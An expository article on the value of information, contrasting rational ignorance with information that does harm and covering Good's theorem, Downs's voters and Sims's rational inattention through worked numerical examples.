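# Rational ignorance and harmful information: when declining to learn saves a cost and when learning itself does damage

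## The value of information and two reasons to decline it

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it chooses. The concept belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the state of the world. Statisticians use it to judge whether an experiment is worth its cost, and biologists use it to explain why animals respond to some cues and ignore others.

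Agents often decline information, and they can do so for two different reasons. The first is that getting the information, or working through it, may take more money, time or effort than a better decision would return. An agent who declines for this reason is rationally ignorant, and would accept the same information if it took none of these. The second is that the information may be harmful, leaving the agent worse off even if it is free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first look up who the villain is. The summary is free, but it spoils the crime novel, which is the better book.

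The gross value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from deciding with the information rather than without it, before subtracting the cost of getting and processing it. The net value is the gross value minus that cost. Information is free when that cost is zero or negligible. Rational ignorance means declining information whose gross value is at least zero but less than its cost, while harmful information has a gross value below zero. People confuse the two because the net value is negative in both cases.

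### A product launch

Suppose a firm must decide whether to launch a product. The launch pays 100 if the product is good and loses 100 if it is bad, and not launching pays 0. The firm puts the chance of a good product at 0.6. If it decides now, it should launch, because its expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, which is more than 0.

Now suppose the firm runs a perfect test before deciding whether to launch. With probability 0.6 the product is good, and the firm launches and earns 100. Otherwise it stays out and earns 0. The expected payoff is 60, so the gross value of the test is 60 − 20 = 40.

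A weaker test gives the correct result 70% of the time, whether the product is good or bad. The firm will see a favourable result with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After such a result, the chance that the product is good is 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, and launching is worth about 55.6. An unfavourable result has probability 0.46 and lowers the chance of a good product to about 0.39. Launching would then lose about 21.7 on average, so the firm stays out. Its expected payoff is 0.54 × 55.6 = 30 with the test and 20 without it, so the test's gross value is 10. Equivalently, the test spares the firm a bad launch in 28% of cases and makes it miss a good one in 18%, and since each is worth 100, the net gain is 10.

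If each test costs 15, the firm should buy the perfect one, for a net gain of 25, and decline the weaker one, on which it would lose 5. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing to the firm, because the product is more likely good than bad even after an unfavourable result, so the firm launches whatever the result.

| Accuracy of the test | Expected payoff before the fee | Gross value | Net value at a fee of 15 |
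|---|---|---|---|
| no test | 20 | – | – |
| 55% | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| 70% | 30 | 10 | −5 |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 25 |

Two of the net values are negative, but none of the gross values are. In this example, the gross value at accuracies of 60% or higher is 100 times the accuracy, minus 60, so a fee of 15 is worth paying only if the test is right more than 75% of the time.

The 55% test would do damage, though, if the firm's own rules obliged it to follow the result. It would then launch a good product with probability 0.33 and a bad one with probability 0.18, for an expected payoff of 15, which is 5 less than with no test, even before the fee. The firm avoids this loss in the table because it can launch whatever the result.

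### Free to ignore an observation

The statistician L. J. Savage made this protection central to his account in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). He compares a basic decision among several acts with what he calls the derived decision, in which the person chooses in advance which act to take on each possible result of an observation. Some of these plans assign the same act to every result, so "the person is free to ignore the observation" and can still achieve whatever was possible without it.

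His worked example is a shopper who may buy up to three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. Given what the shopper knows, buying one pound is best and is worth 1 utile (a unit of utility). The shopper can first taste a few grapes or ask another customer, an observation with five possible outcomes. Since the shopper can buy zero, one, two or three pounds after each outcome, there are 1,024 possible plans, of which only four disregard the outcome. The best plan is to buy nothing after the worst outcome, one pound after the second or third, two pounds after the fourth and three after the best. This plan is worth about 1.26 utiles, so the observation is worth making if it uses up no more than about 0.26 utile. Knowing the quality for certain would raise the value to 2 utiles, so the observation provides about a quarter of the gain from perfect information.

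When an observation has a cost, Savage subtracts the expected cost from the value of the derived decision, and the person chooses the observation with the largest remainder. The observation's net value is that remainder minus the value of the basic decision. Savage acknowledged that the subtraction is a simplification. A manufacturer who tests an electric fuse by blowing it has used up the fuse, and subtracting the same amount from the value of every later act doesn't properly describe that loss.

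This argument works only if the freedom to ignore information means being able to receive it and still do, *with the same results*, what one would have done without it. The reader of the crime novel can still read it after learning who the villain is, but she can't enjoy it as much.

### Good's theorem

According to Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who maximises expected utility, provided certain conditions hold. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, in an article on the principle of total evidence, the rule that one should use all the evidence one has. Skyrms sets out the proof, which requires few assumptions, in *The Value of Knowledge*.

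Take the act the agent would choose now, without the information, and call it the default. Its expected utility is an average over the possible results of the observation: for each result, the probability of that result times the expected utility of the default given that result. An agent who waits for the result can choose again each time. For every single result, the best act given that result is at least as good as the default given that result, since the default is one of the acts on offer. If one list of numbers is at least as large as another entry by entry, its average is at least as large too. So the average of the best choices is at least the best average choice:

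Σ P(e) × max EU(act given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(act given e)

Here e ranges over the possible results, and each maximum is over the acts. The two sides differ only in whether the agent averages or chooses first. They are equal when one act is best whatever the result. The gain is strictly positive if any result the agent thinks possible would make the default worse than an alternative.

In the launch example, the test has value only when its result changes the firm's decision. The firm would launch by default, which is worth 55.6 after a favourable result and −21.7 after an unfavourable one, or 20 on average when weighted by their probabilities. If the result is unfavourable, which happens with probability 0.46, the firm can wait and get 0 instead of −21.7. The gross value of the 70% test is therefore 0.46 × 21.7, or 10.

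Frank Ramsey had a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished for decades. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, treats the best result an agent can expect as a function of the probability p it gives to some proposition, and shows that under his assumptions this curve bends upward everywhere. Evidence moves the agent from p to a higher or lower probability. The result the agent can expect if it learns the evidence before acting is the height, at p, of the straight line joining those two points of the curve. The line runs above the curve, and the vertical gap at p is the gain from learning the evidence. Ramsey notes that the gap vanishes only when the evidence is irrelevant to the proposition.

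In the launch example, the curve is flat at 0 until p reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 100. Evidence is worth nothing if p stays on the rising part whatever the result, even when the evidence is relevant to the product's quality, as the 55% test is. Ramsey avoids this by letting the agent adjust its action continuously, so any change in belief calls for some change in action.

As Skyrms observes, Good made no great claim to originality. He cited Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 treatment and a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley as partial anticipations. Savage, in his book first published in 1954, leaves the inequality to the reader as one of a series of exercises. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) adds a previously neglected forerunner, a 1931 paper in which Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities relative to many data.

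### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem has no counterexamples within its conditions. Apparent exceptions are cases where a condition fails, and some conditions are easy to overlook because the proof's notation hides them. Between them, Skyrms and Wheeler (in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*) identify the following conditions.

1. The information is free. This excludes fees and delays, and also the effort of making sense of what one has received.
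2. Learning the information does not alter the states of the world, what each act would bring about in them, or what other people do. This excludes the Abbott and Costello routine in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it, and it excludes games in which the other players act differently because they know the agent is informed.
3. The agent updates by conditionalisation: after learning a result, its probability for each state is the probability it previously gave to that state on the supposition of that result. This excludes an agent who expects to draw the wrong lesson, such as Skyrms's prisoner, whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.
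4. The agent keeps its preferences. This excludes news that changes what the agent wants, so that the informed choice serves aims it does not have now.
5. The agent will choose by expected utility after learning, and is certain of this beforehand. This excludes Skyrms's compulsive loser, who reasons correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst act, along with less exotic people whose later choices depart from their plan.

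It can be hard to say which condition has failed. Savage discusses a sick man who already has the best care and could find out whether his illness is mortal. The man can live somewhat cheerfully while he only fears death, but certainty would make the rest of his life agony. Savage hesitates to call him irrational for not asking. He suggests that the psychological harm may be a cost of information that seems free, though he grants that this reading may seem forced. By the definitions above, the man's case is one of harm. He pays nothing for the result and can understand it without effort. His treatment would stay the same, but knowing would change what it is like to live through it, so the gross value of the information is negative.

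*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* uses the example of a crime novel, which has the same structure, to show a gap in the usual way of modelling such cases. The reader's enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is, whoever it may be. If she only supposes that the gardener did it, she still expects to enjoy the book, but once she finds out, she no longer does. She has then learned both that the gardener did it and that she knows it. A model that conditions only on the gardener's guilt leaves out her knowledge of it, which is what spoils the book.

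The theorem holds under weaker assumptions than conditionalisation. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves the same result for evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain, as when one glimpses a colour in bad light. Skyrms assumes even less, requiring only that the agent regard the coming change in its beliefs as learning. This implies that the agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it may come to hold. The firm with the 70% test meets this condition, since 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.39 ≈ 0.6, its present probability, but the prisoner with the worm does not.

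The requirement to choose by expected utility is harder to relax. An imperfect test can mislead, as the 70% test does when it leads the firm to give up a good launch in 18 cases out of 100. An agent that maximizes expected utility weighs those cases against the 28 in which the test prevents a loss, and chooses to use the test. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may decline it. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* describes situations in which the possible gains from good evidence do not make up for the risk of being misled, and attributes the conflict between instrumental and epistemic rationality to the nature of rational action as well as to limited resources.

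Good's theorem also depends on the version of expected utility theory. It holds in Savage's theory, where the probabilities of the states do not shift with the act, but fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she foresaw that the chooser would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms supposes that the chooser may first look inside for free, and that the predictor is just as accurate for people who get this offer. A follower of the evidential theory will presumably refuse, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

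### An organism that does better in ignorance

Biologists have applied the theorem to evolution by replacing utility with reproductive value, an organism's expected contribution to later generations. In this version, information can never lower an organism's fitness if collecting it has no cost. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall 2017, in the 2018 volume of *Ecology and Evolution*) seems to contradict this. It gives conditions under which the reproductive value of information is negative and the organism does better by remaining ignorant. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think the paper had discovered harmful information in nature.

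Field and Bonsall define the value of information, I, as the expected reproductive value of the best action after an observation minus that of the best action without it. They prove that this gross value, which leaves out the cost of collecting the information, is never negative. It is zero when the animal does equally well with or without the observation. This can happen when the environment is so constant that only one observation can occur, when an emergency leaves only one action with any reproductive value, or in mixtures of the two, such as when an animal may notice a cue but cannot respond to it adequately. When they subtract a collection cost c from the value of every action taken afterwards, I = −c in these cases.

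The letter I now stands for net value, whereas earlier it stood for gross value. An organism whose information has a net value of −c is like the firm that pays 15 for the 55% test, gains nothing from it and ends up 15 down. This is the simplest case of rational ignorance. More generally, an organism does better to stay ignorant whenever the cost of information exceeds its gross value, even if the information is of some use.

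Field and Bonsall include the cost because natural selection acts on the whole process of collecting and using information, so an organism's fitness depends on the net value. They apply this mainly to sleep, in which an animal responds less to its surroundings than it does at rest. If predators are reliably absent for some hours, keeping watch will not change what the animal does, so even a small cost of watching makes it better to shut the senses down. They also suggest that animals that stop behaving like good Bayesians in complex environments may do so because the cost of collecting information has become too high. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper is theoretical and measures neither the cost nor the benefit in any species. Both also depend on the cost of collecting information, so neither implies that an animal would lose anything by watching if watching had no cost.

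One remark in the paper appears to describe information that does harm even when collecting it has no cost. Field and Bonsall point out that the average gain from information can be a poor guide to the typical gain, which may be negative if the distribution is skewed. They conclude that an organism following a rule of thumb based on what it typically experiences would not benefit from collecting information.

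If the product instead has a 0.3 chance of earning 400 and a 0.7 chance of losing 100, launching at once is worth 50, and a free perfect test raises the expected payoff to 120. Seven times out of ten the result is bad, the firm cancels the launch, and its expected payoff falls from 50 to 0, which is a gain of −50 on Field and Bonsall's measure. But the test has saved the firm from losing 100. The −50 reflects bad news about the product, because the measure is the difference between what the firm expected before the test and what it expects after. The test's value should be measured against what the firm would have got from the same product without the test.

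Research on phages, viruses that infect bacteria, shows how biologists can measure the value of information separately from the resources used to gather it. *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* simulates competition between a phage with a fixed strategy and one that adapts to information from its environment. When each releases 15 new viruses from a cell it bursts, the adaptive phage drives the other out. The simulation then lowers the adaptive phage's number, as if gathering information used up resources, until the advantage disappears somewhere between 12 and 13. The information is therefore worth between two and three viruses per burst to the adaptive phage, however many resources it actually uses to gather that information.

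## Voters who do not study the candidates

The best-known case of rational ignorance is the citizen who votes without studying the candidates. The economist Anthony Downs used the phrase for such voters in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He modelled parties as competitors for office and citizens as people who vote for whichever party would serve them best.

### The return on an evening of study

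Downs applies one rule to every decision, which is to do something if the extra gain exceeds the extra cost. The cost of a piece of political information is what else the voter could have got with the same time and money. Voters rarely know the cost or the gain beforehand, so they have to rely on what they expect each to be.

Downs's calculation excludes the political news that people pick up from colleagues, the newspaper at the barber's and the car radio, because they would spend that time in much the same way if no election were coming. He calls this the stream of "free" information and asks whether a voter should look for anything beyond it.

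What the voter stands to gain is the difference between supporting the party that would really serve her best and supporting another. But her vote changes who governs only if it decides the election. If it doesn't, she gets the same government however well she chose. Downs makes the argument in words, but it comes to a product of three numbers:

expected return = P × B × (q₁ − q₀)

The gross value of the information to a voter is P × B × (q₁ − q₀), where P is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the better winner is worth to her, and q₀ and q₁ are her chances of picking the better candidate without and with study. This value can be tiny but not negative, so Downs's case against studying depends entirely on the cost of studying.

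Suppose a voter has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a win by the better candidate is worth $1,000 to her, and studying raises her chance of picking that candidate from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected return from studying is $1,000 × 0.2 / 60,000,000, or about a three-thousandth of a cent. If she values a free evening at $10, spending it on the party programmes costs her three million times the expected return.

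Downs says that the return on studying the candidates is negligible however much the voter would lose under the wrong party. In this example, an evening of study is worthwhile only if she has more than $3 billion at stake, so he is right about practically anyone who counts only their own gain. He makes exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, want to sway other people's votes, or lobby the government on a particular policy. In his view, everyone else should rely on the free stream of information.

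Downs thinks a well-informed electorate would be good because parties would then have to follow policies that serve the majority. (He does not consider the games in which an informed electorate ends up worse off.) But each member of the majority benefits from those policies whether or not he studied, and if nobody else studies he cannot produce the benefit alone, so each leaves the work to the others. In his book of the same year, in a passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2017), Downs concludes that "the election does not reflect the true consent of the governed."

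### How often one vote decides

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated that an American voter had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A week before the election, they used state polls to estimate the chance that a candidate would need a given state to win the electoral college, and the chance of a tied vote there if so. They multiplied the two to get the chance that one vote in that state would decide the presidency. It was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

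Estimates for other elections can be much higher. For 2016, Gelman (2016) put the chance at 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, while a voter in Oklahoma or Maryland had almost no chance of affecting the electoral college. No presidential election has come down to a single vote, so all these numbers depend on a forecasting model. A proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, reported in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. It follows that in a single-level election whose result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance that one vote decides the result can't be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters.

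Even with a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding the election, a self-interested voter's expected return from studying the candidates is only a hundredth of a cent. The return is much larger if she cares about other people. Suppose she counts a benefit of $50 for each of 300 million citizens. The stake is then $15 billion, and the same improvement in her choice is worth $50 at the average chance of deciding the election.

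| Chance of deciding | Return on a personal stake of $1,000 | Return on $50 for each of 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 million | 0.0003 cents | $50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.002 cents | $300 |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.01 cents | $1,500 |

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, use this reasoning to explain why people vote in large elections. As the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the result shrinks roughly in proportion, but the number of people who gain from the better winner grows in proportion. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) quotes Gelman's explanation that the product of the two therefore approaches a constant above zero. Turnout also corrects itself to some extent, because when fewer people vote, a tie becomes more likely, which raises the expected benefit of each remaining vote.

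This argument defends the decision to vote, but it also applies to studying. Someone who would otherwise pick a candidate by tossing a coin does no good, on average, by voting, so all of her $50 depends on studying. A public-spirited voter who can raise her chance of picking the better candidate from 0.5 to 0.7 in one evening should therefore spend the evening studying, and she can't use Downs's reason as an excuse if she doesn't.

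An unselfish voter may have a good reason to vote without studying the candidates. Suppose that the information she picks up without effort already gives her a 0.6 chance of choosing the better one. Voting on what she knows is then worth $25, and raising 0.6 to 0.7 is worth another $25. If voting takes an hour and studying takes ten, she can sensibly vote without studying. The figure of 0.7 is also optimistic. It is harder to find out which candidate would be better for 300 million people than which would be better for oneself, and if a week of reading moves her only from 0.5 to 0.51, it is worth $2.50. It is safe to conclude that ignorance is rational for selfish voters, but whether it is rational for unselfish ones depends on how much study improves a vote, which is the number in the formula that we know least about.

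### Paying people to know things

American voters know little about politics. Caplan's *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* reproduces figures showing that about 94% of adults know that a president's term is four years, but only 52% know that each state has two senators and 30% that House members serve for two years. These figures broadly fit Downs's theory, since the president comes up in ordinary conversation far more than the House calendar does, but they also fit the view that people find politics dull or difficult. Showing that the cost of learning is the cause requires changing that cost, or the reward for learning, and seeing whether people's knowledge changes.

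Prior and Lupia (2008), in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,220 American adults online in the two weeks before the 2004 presidential election. They asked 14 factual questions, mostly on campaign subjects such as the unemployment rate and the candidates' tax plans. Half of the respondents had one minute for each question. The other half had 24 hours for the whole set and could look things up and change their answers. Within each half, a randomly selected group earned a dollar for every correct answer.

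| Average number correct out of 14 | One minute per question | 24 hours for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| $1 per correct answer | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Payment alone raised the score by 11%, extra time alone by 18%, and the two together by 24%. People with one minute had little chance to learn anything new, so the dollar must have raised their scores mostly by making them search their memories harder. Some of what surveys record as political ignorance is therefore a lack of effort in answering.

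Extra time helped most among people who don't normally keep up with politics. Those who said they follow public affairs "some of the time" improved by 36% without any payment, while those who follow them "most of the time" improved by 2%. Many less interested people seem not to memorise political facts but can find them when they need them. Such voters do badly in an unannounced quiz but may still be reasonably well informed on election day. Prior and Lupia caution that this skill shows only a potential for informed choice, since they did not observe whether people use it before they vote.

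The two groups with 24 hours provide the most direct test of Downs, because both could look up the answers but only one had a financial reason to. Their averages were 5.4 and 5.6. Based on the reported spread of scores, the standard error of that difference is about 0.25, so these two groups alone do not show that the dollar made anyone learn more. Payment did have a significant effect across all four groups, but the data are insufficient to tell whether it has less effect on looking things up than on remembering them.

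People with a whole day, an internet connection and a dollar for each answer still got fewer than half of the questions right. This doesn't necessarily count against Downs, even though each answer took little effort to find. If finding one takes five minutes, the pay is $12 an hour, and plenty of people would turn that down. The experiment shows that time and effort affect how much people appear to know. It doesn't show that they explain most of people's ignorance, and it doesn't test the part of the calculation on which Downs relies, the small chance that one vote decides the election.

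In *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013), the legal scholar Ilya Somin imagines an average voter who learns that she will sit on a small committee to choose the next president, where her vote is much more likely to decide the outcome. He thinks that she would study much harder, and he points to jurors, who decide in small groups and perform better than voters. The committee example is persuasive, but the jurors are weaker evidence, because a juror has to sit in court and hear the case anyway, so she gets the information with almost no extra effort.

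### Confident voters who share the same mistakes

Bryan Caplan, an economist, accepts Downs's arithmetic but thinks it explains too little. If voters were merely uninformed, their errors would be random and should be fairly harmless, even if most voters were ignorant. In his example, 10% of voters know what they are doing and the other 90% toss a coin. In a large electorate, the coin-tossers split almost evenly, giving each candidate about 45% of the total vote, so whoever wins most of the informed voters wins the election.

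Caplan argues that voters' errors are not random. A 1996 survey put the same questions about the economy to 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 randomly selected Americans. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions, and the public was consistently more pessimistic and more suspicious of markets and foreigners. For example, 89% of the economists attributed that year's rise in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 26% of the public. To test whether the economists were the biased group, Caplan checked whether their high incomes, secure jobs or political views explained the gap. He found that they did not, though he grants that economists could be wrong for some other reason.

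Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, offers an explanation for biased beliefs held with great certainty. People get satisfaction from some beliefs whether or not they are true. In most of life, acting on a false belief harms the person who holds it, so people limit how much they indulge in such beliefs. Holding a false belief about trade policy does an individual voter almost no harm, because her vote almost never decides anything, so she can indulge in it freely. Caplan calls this rational irrationality.

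A defender of Downs can explain part of the evidence without Caplan's theory. Downs did not expect ignorant voters' errors to be random. His article describes persuaders, who pass on only the facts that favour their side and have most influence where voters know least. An electorate that relies on free information can therefore drift in the same direction. This explains shared mistakes better than it explains the certainty of the voters Caplan describes, because voters who know they have heard only what partisans chose to tell them should have doubts.

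The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argues in *Truth Isn't Self-Evident; Mistake Isn't Deliberate* (2006) that Caplan has to assume people know their comfortable beliefs are false, and that he gives no evidence for this. People who hold a mistaken view of trade may simply believe it. The objection is fair if the voter must first work out the truth and then reject it, but a slight suspicion may be enough to keep her from looking. Suppose a belief gives her comfort worth $5, and she sees one chance in a thousand that a certain article would talk her out of it. The expected loss of comfort from reading it is half a cent, more than a thousand times the three-thousandth of a cent that a large improvement in her vote would be worth to her.

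If this is how she reasons, she isn't rationally ignorant. She wouldn't want to know what the article says even if she could learn it without any time or effort, so its gross value to her is negative, like that of the diagnosis to Savage's sick man. Somin, who defends both Downs and Caplan, lists the pain of giving up a cherished belief next to the time and effort of evaluating evidence, as if a voter avoided all of them for the same reason. Making political information quicker to absorb would reduce the time and effort but not the pain.

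### Facts that nobody knows to look for

Evans and Friedman (2011), in *“Search” vs. “Browse”*, attack the calculation behind rational ignorance. Economists picture someone who searches for a known kind of information and can estimate its value beforehand. A more deeply ignorant person does not know which facts exist or which of them matter, and so cannot make that estimate. Evans and Friedman call this radical ignorance, which they think explains mistakes that nobody chose to make.

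Friedman applied the idea to voters in an exchange with Somin. A voter who thinks she already understands an issue has no reason to look for a policy's side effect that would change her mind, even if it is easy to find. *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (2013) also cites survey evidence that voters do not reason as Downs says they do. About 70% of them call their vote "really important," and 89% give influence on government policy as an important reason for voting. Friedman adds that people do not vote at random, so they must think they know enough, and that ignorance has persisted even as information has become far easier to get.

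The last two points carry little weight. Downs never expected voters to choose at random, because they have the free stream of information and can judge a party by its general ideology without studying its policies. He also counted the time it takes to absorb information as part of its cost. A newspaper that becomes free still takes half an hour to read, which is far more time than a benefit of a fraction of a cent would justify. Somin argues that the same trend supports his own side, because the internet makes it hard to remain unaware of how much there is to know.

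Somin's best evidence is voters' ignorance of facts that were obviously relevant. In 2010 most Americans called the economy the most important issue in the election, yet two-thirds did not know that it had grown over the previous year. In reply to the surveys, he argues that people demand less information for a decision when less depends on it. For example, he is willing to name the best film of 2012 without having seen most of the others, but would look into it properly if he alone awarded the Oscar.

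People can often estimate the value of information without knowing what it contains. In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to take a doctorate in philosophy and can ask recent graduates how it turned out. Similarly, the firm in the launch example valued its imperfect test at 10 before it saw any result. The firm did need to know that the test existed and how often it was right, and a voter who has never heard of a policy's side effects knows nothing comparable about them. But a selfish voter doesn't need to, because there is a limit to what any information could be worth to her. Even if perfect knowledge of everything relevant raised her chance of choosing correctly from 0.5 to 1, it would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent to her with $1,000 at stake.

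That reply works only for someone who realises how small the chance of deciding the election is, so the 70% figure is the most serious part of Friedman's case. Somin answers that people had a working sense of such things long before Downs wrote them down, just as they traded before anyone had a theory of trade. That may be true, but voters who meant what they told the survey do not seem to have that sense. The respondents may instead have been thinking of what the election means for the whole country, in which case the public-spirited calculation applies to them and the ceiling is much higher.

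The two explanations call for different remedies, which suggests a way to test them. Somin points out that if voters are ignorant by oversight, telling them that they are missing useful information should lead many of them to look for it, much as warnings about smoking led people to quit. Voters who have decided that political information isn't worth their time would ignore the same warning.

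## Decision makers with limited attention

Downs counted the time it takes to read a newspaper as part of its cost, even when the newspaper is free. The economist Christopher Sims built a theory on that part of the cost. Sims, whose best-known article on the subject appeared in 2003, assumed that people already have the data but cannot take in all of it, so they have to choose what to look at and how closely. Rational inattention is this choice of how precisely to process available information when processing is costly or limited.

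Economists before Sims mostly studied people who pay to obtain information. Sims gives the example of a prospector who has to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil underground. An investor with a thousand share prices on her screen doesn't have to pay to obtain them, but she does have to decide which ones to read. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Andrew Caplin (2016) doubts that the two situations are sharply different, since someone who pays for information may still not absorb all of it. Either way, someone who skims a report because reading it closely isn't worth the effort is rationally ignorant of whatever she misses.

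### Entropy and mutual information

To put a price on attention, Sims needed a measure of how much a person takes in. He borrowed one from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of an uncertain quantity measures how unsure someone is about it:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible state, and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain. With two equally likely states, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one of the two states has a probability of 0.9, entropy is 0.33 nats.

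Mutual information is the amount by which a person expects her entropy to fall when she learns something. In the launch example, the perfect test provides 0.67 nats about the product and the 70% test about 0.08. The 55% test was worth nothing to the firm but still provides about 0.005 nats, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether what someone learns is useful.

An agent with limited attention then chooses what to learn, and what to do after learning it, so as to maximise

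expected payoff − λ × mutual information

where λ is the cost of one nat. Sims's 2003 article instead set a fixed limit on the number of nats, but many later models let people take in more at a price. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, defend this measure partly because mutual information is proportional to the number of signals a person needs on average if the information reaches her in the most efficient code. That defence assumes that she can get an answer to any question she likes, however the data are presented.

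### Two states at half a unit per nat

Suppose an agent must say which of two equally likely states is true. It earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and attention costs 0.5 per nat. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Learning the state for certain takes 0.69 nats, so it earns 1 but costs 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35, which leaves 0.65.

The agent can do better by stopping short of certainty. It needs only two signals, one for each answer, because telling apart two signals that lead to the same answer would waste attention. If it is right with probability q in both states, its net payoff is

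q − 0.5 × [ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

A small increase in q raises the expected payoff by the same amount and the cost by 0.5 × ln(q/(1 − q)) times that amount. The agent should therefore stop when ln(q/(1 − q)) = 2, where the odds of being right are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and q = 0.88. The agent takes in 0.33 nats of information at a cost of 0.16, for a net payoff of 0.72. Eliminating its remaining mistakes would add 0.12 to the expected payoff and 0.18 to the cost.

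Now suppose one state has a prior probability of 0.9. The agent does best to name that state without learning anything, which earns 0.9 on average. Becoming certain would add 0.1 but cost 0.16. Partial information isn't worthwhile either, because at this information cost the agent never chooses to become more than 88% sure, and it is already 90% sure.

For any prior between 0.12 and 0.88, the agent studies until it is 88% sure of one state or the other. The prior affects only how often it gives each answer. With a prior of 0.7, for example, it names the initially more likely state 76% of the time.

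| Prior probability of the likelier state | Nats taken in | Chance of being right | Gross value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that pays no attention is right most often, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much someone has learned.

### The logit rule

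Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay solved the problem for any number of actions in 2015. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt set out the result, an agent who faces this cost chooses action a in a given state with probability

P(a | state) = P(a) × exp(u(a, state)/λ) / Σ P(b) × exp(u(b, state)/λ)

where u is the payoff, P(a) is how often the agent chooses a across all states, and the sum covers every available action b. Apart from the P(a) terms, this is the logit formula, which economists have long used to describe how people choose among a few options. They usually put the randomness down to tastes that vary. Here the tastes are fixed, and the randomness comes from mistakes that would cost too much to avoid.

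With even odds, the P(a) terms cancel and the formula gives e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. With a prior of 0.7 they don't cancel, and the agent favours the likelier state. It recognises that state 96% of the time when it occurs, but the other only 70% of the time.

The same lean can produce discrimination. Suppose an employer earns 1 for hiring a suitable applicant or rejecting an unsuitable one, and has the same attention cost as before. If 70% of one group is suitable, the employer hires 96% of its suitable members and 30% of its unsuitable ones. If only 30% of another group is suitable, the figures are 70% and 4%. Equally suitable applicants from the two groups have different chances because the employer starts with different expectations and stops reading when learning more isn't worth the cost. If the employer is sure enough about a group beforehand, it doesn't read that group's applications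 at all.

The P(a) terms also solve an old problem with the ordinary logit formula. If half of all commuters take the train and half take a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the ordinary formula predicts that a third will take each. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that the train should keep its half. The train does keep its half under rational inattention, because nobody gains by paying attention to the colour of a bus.

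Sims was originally interested in why prices and spending respond so slowly to economic news. Maćkowiak and colleagues show how inattention can explain this with the example of a manager who sets a price when costs are uncertain. The manager's loss is r times the square of the gap between the actual and the ideal price. If the variance of the ideal price is σ², the price moves on average by a fraction 1 − λ/(2rσ²) of the ideal change, or not at all if that number is negative. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1, the manager makes three-quarters of the ideal adjustment when the variance is 1, and ignores costs completely when it is 0.25 or less. So a firm can react strongly to large swings in its own market and hardly at all to small movements in the wider economy.

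### Measuring attention with coloured balls

Attention is hard to observe. As Caplin points out, someone who picks an orange when an apple is also available may prefer oranges or may not have noticed the apple. An experimenter can infer more about attention by controlling the true state and recording how often people choose each action in each state. If their choices change with the state, they must have learned something about it.

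Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out what such records must look like if people weigh the benefit of attention against its cost, whatever that cost may be. People must make the best use of what they have learned, and swapping what they learn in one problem with what they learn in another must not raise their total payoff. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, gives an example that breaks the second condition. Someone is right three-quarters of the time when a correct answer pays 10, but only two-thirds of the time when it pays 20. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise the total expected payoff from 20.8 to 21.7 without changing the total cost, so no cost of attention can explain this behaviour.

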